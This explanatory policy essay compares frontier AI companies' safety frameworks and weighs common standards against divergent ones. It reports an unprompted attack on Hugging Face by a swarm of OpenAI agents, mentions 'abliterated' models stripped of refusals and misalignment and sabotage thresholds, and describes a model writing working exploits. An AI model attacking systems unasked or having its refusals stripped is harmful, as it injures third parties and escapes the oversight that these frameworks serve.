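Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control. These companies revise their frameworks often. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, found that all five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.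 It credited Meta with provisions on loss of control.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models, and a board committee has an oversight role. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the advisory group. Google DeepMind assigns responsibility to a safety council, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparison led from Oxford University (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025). The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

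Anthropic has the most detailed rules on outside review. It must commission a review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive the report with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review at any time. OpenAI's framework provides for outside evaluations and stress tests of its safeguards. The institute recommended independent audits for Google DeepMind and an auditing mechanism for Meta.

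### Anthropic's rewrite and the problem of rivals

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and had reached the ninth version by July 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

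Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed this. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not unconditionally promise to follow those recommendations. It attributes this to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the careless companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

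An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed those safeguards, and delay until it does. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is probably the case that worries people most. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it has not promised to.

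This freedom comes with some conditions. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' systems create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. When Anthropic relies on such an argument and the risk across the industry is high, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. Still, Anthropic itself judges how far behind its rivals are, often with little information about what they are building.

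The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledge depend on competitors. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic reverse the change. All four are among the eight companies that METR credited with conditions for halting development. The eight may still have such conditions in writing, but at least half of them now promise less than before.

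The frameworks have therefore moved closer together on pausing, towards weaker promises, and also on misalignment. Google DeepMind has added misalignment to its framework, Anthropic has a threshold for it, and Meta now addresses loss of control. On weapons, Anthropic has dropped nuclear and radiological threats from its thresholds, which brings it closer to OpenAI and further from Google DeepMind. The trend on cyberattacks is less clear, because METR's table listed them under Anthropic's Version 2.2 but none of the four thresholds in Version 3.4 covers them.

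Anthropic has also become less specific about how it will test and protect its models. The 2024 version of its framework replaced evaluations chosen in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. In 2026, the company dropped its lists of required controls for future models and asked instead for a strong argument that the risk is contained. This approach resembles the safety cases that engineers write for trains and self-driving vehicles. It suits a technology that changes quickly, but it makes companies harder to compare. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

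### GPT-6 Astra under three frameworks

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a High capability requires strong safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A Critical capability requires safeguards during development even if no release is planned, but it does not rule out release. OpenAI began a limited rollout on 3 September and, as Axios reported, restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

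Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework would almost certainly apply to a model like Astra. It includes cyberattacks as a risk category and sets a Critical Capability Level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model that made a new kind of severe attack possible would reach that level. It might well have reached it earlier, since "heightened risk" sounds closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to OpenAI's Critical one. Google DeepMind would then have to consider safeguards for the release and security for the weights. METR also lists Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

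Under Anthropic's Version 3.4, the same cyber capability would not cross any threshold on its own. It could help a model meet the misalignment threshold, which covers AI systems with access to sensitive assets that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, because skill at hacking makes sabotage more plausible. If the model were significantly more capable overall than its predecessors, Anthropic would also have to publish an analysis of its risks, but the policy requires this analysis only for chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research. Anthropic could add a discussion of cyberattacks, and would have to explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess.

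Anthropic does take cyber risk into account. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them. Some runs cost less than $50. The institute includes Mythos among the systems that companies judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions, and a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, reached the public only in June 2026. The policy's changelog mentions no cyber threshold removed between February and July, so the company seems to have restricted Mythos without a threshold that required it to.

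OpenAI and Anthropic both imposed restrictions, though from their thresholds alone one would have expected only OpenAI to restrict a model like this. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to a published rule on cyberattacks, but have to rely more on Anthropic's judgment.

### How the frameworks compare with international standards

Ziosi and colleagues instead compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with established risk management standards. They mainly used ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. They also drew on ISO 14971, for medical devices, and a guide to writing safety into standards. They compared them at each stage of risk management, from deciding which risks are acceptable to dealing with them.

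The frameworks have useful features that the general standards lack. They specify particular dangers in advance, when to test for them and what consequences the results have. Some provide for reporting serious incidents, and some for tests by outsiders, which the standards rarely mention.

The frameworks often leave out the reasoning that connects a test to a risk. In risk management, risk combines the severity of an outcome with its likelihood. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, which only partly determines either. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often did not explain why they had put a threshold where they did, or how a test result translated into severity and likelihood. This makes it hard to tell whether a company's cyber and biological thresholds represent similar levels of danger, let alone whether two companies' thresholds do.

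The standards also separate the managers who are accountable for risk from the people who oversee them. The frameworks do this unevenly, partly because the companies are organised differently. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly make frontier AI, while Google, Microsoft and Meta develop it inside much larger businesses. Most of the frameworks are vague about whether the people responsible for managing risk will have enough staff and money.

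Ziosi and colleagues recommend taking the structure from the standards and the specific tests and thresholds from the frameworks. Their team included people from the AI Standards Hub and the Standards Council of Canada, who could be expected to see value in standards. They acknowledge, however, that the existing standards are abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind. ISO reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A standard that fixed the details of any one version would have been out of date almost immediately.

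### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute assessed the conduct of nine companies as well as their documents. It gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

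Anthropic came first overall with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. xAI received a D, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− each, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F each. The institute noted that Z.ai had not published a framework, and it told Mistral to publish a full one. Both companies had signed the Seoul pledge, Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu.

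Overall, the institute complained that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and wanted measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to stop a release. The call for measurable thresholds conflicts with Microsoft's case for qualitative ones and with Anthropic's view that nobody can yet specify in much detail which tests will be decisive. Numerical thresholds would make the companies easier to compare, but would be of little use if they measured the wrong thing.

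The grades are best read as informed opinion. The index gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, though neither directly makes a model safer. Readers also can't see how much the experts disagreed, because their grades are confidential. The ranking of the top companies above the bottom ones is fairly convincing because the gap is wide. The difference between OpenAI's 2.28 and Google DeepMind's 2.01, on a scale that runs up to 4.3, is much less convincing.

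xAI shows how two careful comparisons can reach different results. METR credited it with conditions for halting deployment, while the institute found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. The two may have read different versions. The wording also leaves room for both views, since METR quotes xAI's framework as describing thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

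### From the text to the decision

Companies do not always follow their own frameworks exactly, and outsiders usually learn of this only if the company tells them. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and reported several lapses. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several answers, and in one area the tests were not designed to provide the required safety margin. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, because it did not think anyone could measure one reliably. Comparing the old and new texts would reveal the looser rules but not Anthropic's difficulty in meeting the old ones.

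Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has two alternative tests. The first is whether a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so models gain by a factor of 9. At double speed, a year brings two years' progress, or a factor of 81. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026 and admits that the idea has been difficult to pin down.

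In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the speed-up was less than a factor of 2. In November, METR published an outside evaluation, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had access to the private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. This debate required information that the public policy does not contain.

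Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A document published the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether Anthropic thinks it has a highly capable model yet. This matters because the duty to commission outside reviews applies to reports on such models.

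Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a precaution and not a response to any incident. The company wanted to improve its alignment standards and the security of its model weights before training began, and it moved dozens of employees from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

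## The case for a common standard

Anthropic chose to postpone its next model, giving its rivals at least six weeks to gain ground. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking article on the decision, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. In an essay of 30 November 2026, OpenAI says that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards.

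Both companies conclude that the same rules should bind every frontier developer. OpenAI wants shared standards so that progress can continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". Supporters of common rules also argue that auditors need comparable thresholds and that overlapping requirements waste effort, but they agree much less about who should be in charge.

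### Why caution does not pay

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, must each choose between being careful, which means waiting until their safeguards are ready, and being careless. The scores below are invented, and higher is better. Each cell gives A's score, then B's.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is careless** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both companies are careful, they share the market and the risk of a catastrophe is low. If only one is careless, it takes the other's customers and scores 4. The careful company is still exposed to an accident with its rival's model, and scores 0. If both are careless, neither gains an advantage and both are in much more danger.

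Company A scores higher by being careless, whatever B does. If B is careful, A scores 4 by being careless and 3 by being careful. If B is careless, A scores 1 by being careless and 0 by being careful. The same is true for B, so both are careless and score 1 when they could have scored 3. Promising each other to be careful does not help, because each gains by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps it. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

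A common safety floor changes the outcome only if companies are penalised for breaking it. If an authority takes two points from any careless company, being careless alone is worth 2, less than the 3 for being careful. Being careless alongside a careless rival is worth −1, less than the 0 for being careful. Without a penalty, a company gains one point by being careless in either case, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must be greater than one point. The penalty must therefore exceed one point if the authority catches every offender, two if it catches half of them, and ten if it catches one in ten.

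Many standards need no penalties. In *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), an article on why self-interested states make rules together, the political scientist Arthur Stein explains why. In coordination, everyone mainly wants to avoid a clash, and rules enforce themselves because anyone who breaks them suffers at once. A motorist gains nothing by driving on the wrong side of the road. Collaboration solves a prisoners' dilemma and requires monitoring and enforcement. Stein's later book *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990) gives Western Europe's common railway gauge as an example of coordination and the American–Soviet arms control treaties as examples of collaboration. Such treaties have to define cheating explicitly and provide for verification.

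Agreeing on a shared AI vocabulary is mostly a coordination problem, since a company that uses its own definitions mainly confuses its readers, whereas setting a minimum safety standard requires collaboration.

Rivals who meet repeatedly may learn to cooperate without an enforcer, because each can punish the other next time. Stein doubts that this often works between states. A state can cease to exist, so it cannot count on another round, and the stakes are usually too high to risk being exploited even once. The same would be true of AI companies if they believed that one large lead could decide the contest permanently.

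### How well the game fits the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without any guarantee that others would. Companies with exactly the payoffs in the table would never do this. The two labs may have thought the danger to themselves was too great, or they may gain more from a reputation for being careful than the payoffs in the table include.

Amodei (2026) believes that reputation matters a great deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that when recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. Once a few had done so, he says, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and he calls this dynamic a "Race to the Top". Amodei is not a neutral witness, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry where a few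 researchers are very valuable.

Suppose these pressures reduce the score for being the only careless company from 4 to 2. Being careful is then the best reply to a careful rival, but carelessness is still the best reply to a careless one. Two careful companies would stay careful without penalties, as long as each could see what the other was doing. Stein calls this an assurance game and gives extradition treaties as an example, since some states will hand over fugitives only if they are sure that others will too.

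Anthropic's current framework fits the assurance game better than the prisoners' dilemma, because a company in a prisoners' dilemma would take advantage of careful rivals instead of promising to match their safeguards.

Good information might be enough if every company were like this, but a single company that still scores 4 by being careless can lead the others to abandon caution, because once it is careless, they do better to follow. The case for enforcement therefore depends on the least cautious developer, and it holds even if most of the industry would prefer to be careful.

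### Audits and duplicated work

An authority can punish a breach only if it can recognise one, and the current frameworks make this hard. Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, define their weapons thresholds so differently that an auditor could confirm that each had followed its own framework and still not know which was more careful.

At least some such thresholds can be audited. METR audited one in its review of Anthropic's risk report in November and reached a useful conclusion. It is harder to establish whether two companies meet the same minimum, and this is what matters in the game, because each company's best choice depends on what the other is doing.

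Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposes that every frontier company admit a team of evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once and has since begun working with such evaluators. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

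OpenAI puts more weight on measurement. Its paper of 21 September 2026, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, calls for common measurements and incident-reporting procedures. In November it published its models' progress on one candidate measure, perplexity, although the figures were commercially sensitive. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes work by the Appia Foundation to make safety practices interoperable between organisations and countries. The two companies' proposals depend on each other to some extent, because nobody could compare evaluators' detailed reports without a common measure, and that measure would be of little use if each company's reported score went unchecked.

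The argument about wasted effort comes mainly from business. The ICC attributes part of the cost of divergent AI rules to inconsistent terminology and ignorance of existing standards. Even bodies within one country sometimes issue competing guidance.

Duplicate paperwork can reduce safety if the people who do it would otherwise be testing models or improving security. Few people can run a good trial of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and companies cannot quickly train others to do it. But the ICC's argument is about costs, especially for small and medium-sized businesses, few of which could afford to train a frontier model. The largest developers can hire compliance staff. Duplication is probably a bigger problem for outside evaluators, who have to learn a different framework for each company they examine.

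### Who would hold the authority

Amodei's September essay proposed a three-step plan, beginning with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify them. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, without halting training, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so.

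Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The attack did minimal damage, but he feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

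Companies cannot simply arrange this among themselves. An agreement between competitors to slow down looks much like a cartel, which Stein uses as an example of the prisoners' dilemma. The firms would rather collude, but everyone else wants them to compete. Lawyers soon offered AI companies advice on the problem in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would need government support, and he proposed legislation in November.

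His second essay sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises the details. A company would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the government found the risk unacceptable, it could block a release, or even training, through a defined procedure.

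The speed limit would be a waiting period before a new model could help build the next one. Anthropic already makes its frontier models wait 14 days, with an exemption for safety work. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI*, calls the approach "a federal floor, not a ceiling", which would leave states free to be stricter.

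OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, in a statement by its head of global affairs, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The paper of 21 September focuses more on the international level. It proposes a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other, and calls for the United States to lead. It describes the alternative as "a fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system" (quoted in The Standard, *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts*, 2026).

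The November essay adds two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI's intelligence exceeds people's, and these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. The second is that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold, though the essay does not name anyone to judge the demonstration. The two companies also mean different things by pacing. OpenAI says it is only about keeping alignment research ahead of capabilities and "is not about maintaining a predetermined speed", whereas Amodei would write a minimum wait into law.

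The ICC would leave more of the work to industry. It wants companies and other experts to write international standards, and governments to refer to them in regulations and purchasing. It also objects to using standards to advance policy agendas, so it would probably dislike an agency that wrote its own tests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favours an industry body.

An earlier OpenAI statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, compares shared safety principles to building codes and fire standards. The comparison supports Amodei's plan more than it supports a voluntary agreement, because a building inspector can usually order work to stop.

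Critics of Amodei's plan focus on this power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that the regulator would be a single point of failure and that Amodei had not explained how to keep its officials in line.

Freedom Bunker reports his reaction and his complaint that such rules would protect the incumbents. Hot Air alleges that the outside evaluators would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could deal with much of that objection, but Congress would have to write them into the law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

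### What supporters have to show

The game assumes that carelessness is tempting and dangerous, but it does not show that differences between written frameworks make anyone careless. Supporters of a common standard need evidence that these differences weaken safeguards or cause more accidents. The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos are some evidence against their case, since OpenAI and Anthropic acted alike despite their different thresholds.

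They also need a measure that works for different companies' models and closely tracks the danger. With a poor measure, penalties would encourage companies to improve their scores without making their models safer.

Finally, someone needs the power to impose the penalties, and in the United States the obstacle is the president's veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. If all of them backed a bill, they would need only four more senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks a strong standalone AI law would struggle to get that many votes. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft, and possibly for mandatory incident reports.

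In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) supports lighter regulation and so welcomes the same constraint. Even a strong American law would not by itself bind developers in China, and Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them.

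## The case for letting standards differ

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously oppose a single safety standard. They argue that hazards differ, that nobody yet knows which safety methods work best, and that companies following the same standard would all repeat its mistakes. Others suspect the largest AI companies of wanting rules that would hold back their competitors. These arguments are strong against adopting a detailed standard soon, but weaker against setting common minimum requirements.

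### One text for many hazards

ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, has to suit banks as well as chemical plants. It therefore defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers unexpected profits as well as fatal explosions. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for people who write safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares the two and relies on Guide 51 for content, because its guidance is more targeted where lives are at stake. Carmakers wanted a standard even more specific than Guide 51, so they wrote ISO 26262.

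The same reasoning applies to the uses of AI. A hospital and a bank may use the same model, but its errors will hurt people in different ways. NIST, the American standards agency, allows for this in its AI risk guidance through separate profiles for sectors such as healthcare and finance.

The argument that different hazards justify different standards applies much less to the companies that train frontier models. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the hazard is about the same whichever company trained it. Different hazards therefore cannot explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different baselines to measure how much help their models give.

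The developer of a closed model can filter requests and cut off a dangerous user, but the developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, has no such control over downloaded copies. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Catherine Flick, a professor at the University of Staffordshire, describes "abliterated" models, which are copies that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. A rule that requires filters would therefore do little good for open models. A common minimum standard could instead limit the danger that remains after safeguards and let each developer choose how to meet that limit, much as UL 4600 lets makers of self-driving cars choose their own methods.

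### Choosing a method too early

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses the typewriter to show how an industry can settle on a poor standard. In David's account, the QWERTY layout began as a way to stop the type bars of an early machine from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs soon avoided the jams. But touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers used QWERTY. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists more reason to learn it.

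David identified three conditions for this kind of lock-in: the parts of a system depend on one another, as keyboards and typists' skills do; the system becomes cheaper to use as more people adopt it; and switching is expensive.

Arthur (1989) modelled the process mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. The figures below come from one version of his model, which the economist Douglas Puffert reproduces in *Path Dependence*. They show how a technique's value to a new adopter depends on how many people have already adopted it.

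| Previous adopters of the technique | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of technique A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of technique B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter would get 10 from A or 4 from B, so they choose A. This makes A more attractive to the next adopter, while B is still worth only 4 because nobody has tried it, so everyone chooses A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if the same people had chosen it.

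For AI, A might be a fixed list of benchmark tests, which auditors could use immediately, and B might be safety cases, which auditors would need years of practice to judge well. If a standard required the tests now, hardly anyone would get that practice.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that such mistakes last. If people can foresee that B will be better, somebody has a reason to promote it. B's owner could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed David's main example. He had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days, but they found such experiments dubious and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6%. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, went further and found that QWERTY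 and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were each highly efficient adaptations to local needs. If Kay is right, the keyboard is a better example of the benefits of letting standards differ than of lock-in. David himself said his story did not establish how often lock-in happens.

These criticisms weaken the example more than the theory. Puffert points out that lock-in is most likely when people cannot foresee which technique will prove better, and this describes frontier AI well. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing its risks, because the technology changes quickly. Methods of anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A safety method also rarely has an owner who could profit from subsidising its adoption. Formal procedure adds to the problem by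 slowing revision. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 will be more than 16 years old when its replacement arrives.

However, competing manufacturers, offices and typists locked in QWERTY through their own choices, without a standards committee, and AI companies could lock in a safety method the same way. Capability thresholds spread from a few early frameworks to most of the others before anyone had shown that they worked. A standards body with a duty to revise its text might abandon a bad method sooner than a dozen companies that copy one another.

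The 2026 survey also supports waiting less strongly than it first appears to. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems on which experts disagree from problems where companies fail to carry out agreed practice. A standard could deal with the second kind now. They also warn that uncoordinated work on AI risk may lead to duplication and confusion about which guidance applies. It would be reasonable to agree first on basic duties, such as documenting tests and reporting incidents, and to choose thresholds later.

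### Shared errors and unshared lessons

Suppose five companies have each built a model with the same dangerous capability, and any testing method has a 10% chance of missing it. If all five use the same method, there is a 10% chance that they all miss the capability and a 90% chance that they all find it. If they use five methods that fail independently, the chance that all five miss it falls to 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one misses it rises from 10% to 41%.

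Letting companies follow different safety standards improves safety only if they share what they discover and the others act on it in time. It is more dangerous when a single unprotected model is enough to cause a disaster, as might be the case with biological weapons.

A financial example shows how widely an error can spread. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, describes it in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. In 1975, the American securities regulator needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules and designated three firms to provide them. It never published criteria by which other firms could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. Their top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages later helped cause the global financial crisis.

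Having three rating firms was no protection, because all three made the same mistake. The companies that issued the securities paid for the ratings, which gave the firms a similar reason to be generous. AI evaluators could face the same temptation. According to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece in The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

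Most comparisons of AI companies don't show which safety framework works best. METR has compared the frameworks' texts, and the Future of Life Institute has graded the companies' conduct. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the findings, but these compared the models rather than the frameworks. Comparing the frameworks' results would require recording how often each one cleared a model that later proved dangerous, and how often it held back a harmless one.

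There is little data on this. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, cites a report by Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China. The report found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the year to June 2026. Catastrophes are also rare, so even a bad framework may go years without an obvious failure. Near misses would be more informative, and OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour in September. Unless other companies publish comparable reports, they will learn little from the differences between their frameworks.

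### Rules that suit the leaders

Common rules can protect the companies that already lead a market. A small developer may need nearly as many compliance staff as a large one, but has less revenue to pay them. Companies that help write a standard can also influence who passes. The newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that helping to set a safety threshold gives a company some control over when a competitor can release a model.

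Gomez made this objection the day after Amodei published his September essay on slowing AI development. He called the leading American companies "a cartel by any other name" and objected to their request for relief from competition law. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition and consumer regulator, was also suspicious, saying that companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

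Max von Thun, European director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". He accepted that many of their safety concerns were genuine, but also thought the companies were commercially vulnerable. There is some evidence for this. In September, Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, estimated that open-weight models were only just over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

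For open-weight developers, a rule that requires them to monitor users or withdraw a model could amount to a ban. These developers argue that openness makes AI safer. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that many people could examine an open model for flaws, and that open models would stop a few companies from holding all the power. Public scrutiny may well find flaws sooner, but the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

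Ferguson's account of the market suggests the leaders are not yet secure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he had described competition among model developers in August as "pretty ferocious" and thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling. This gives the leaders a motive to seek protection, but it also means the market might withstand some regulation. A rule can benefit Anthropic and still prevent a disaster, so the motive alone does not determine whether the rule is good.

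Most of these critics do not want every company to set its own rules, either. Gomez says that the risks are real and that the world should confront them in a coordinated way, with solutions from governments and the public in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Von Thun points to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. Both men object mainly to who would write the rules. Legislators could meet much of their objection by writing the rules in public, giving smaller companies a say and applying the strictest duties only to the most capable models.

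### Whether the market is enough

Zuckerberg goes further than Gomez or von Thun, arguing in a post of 15 September 2026 that every lab already has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace. He reasons that users will avoid agents that do not follow their instructions, and that a company is liable if its system causes harm (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its competitors to wait. Zuckerberg also supports independent evaluation and wants a larger and more diverse set of evaluators.

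The delay, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses, shows that a company can act alone. But customers mainly punish products that fail them. A model that follows instructions perfectly would satisfy someone who wants help with a cyberattack, and the victims have no say in which model the attacker buys. Liability covers some harm to outsiders, but the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay.

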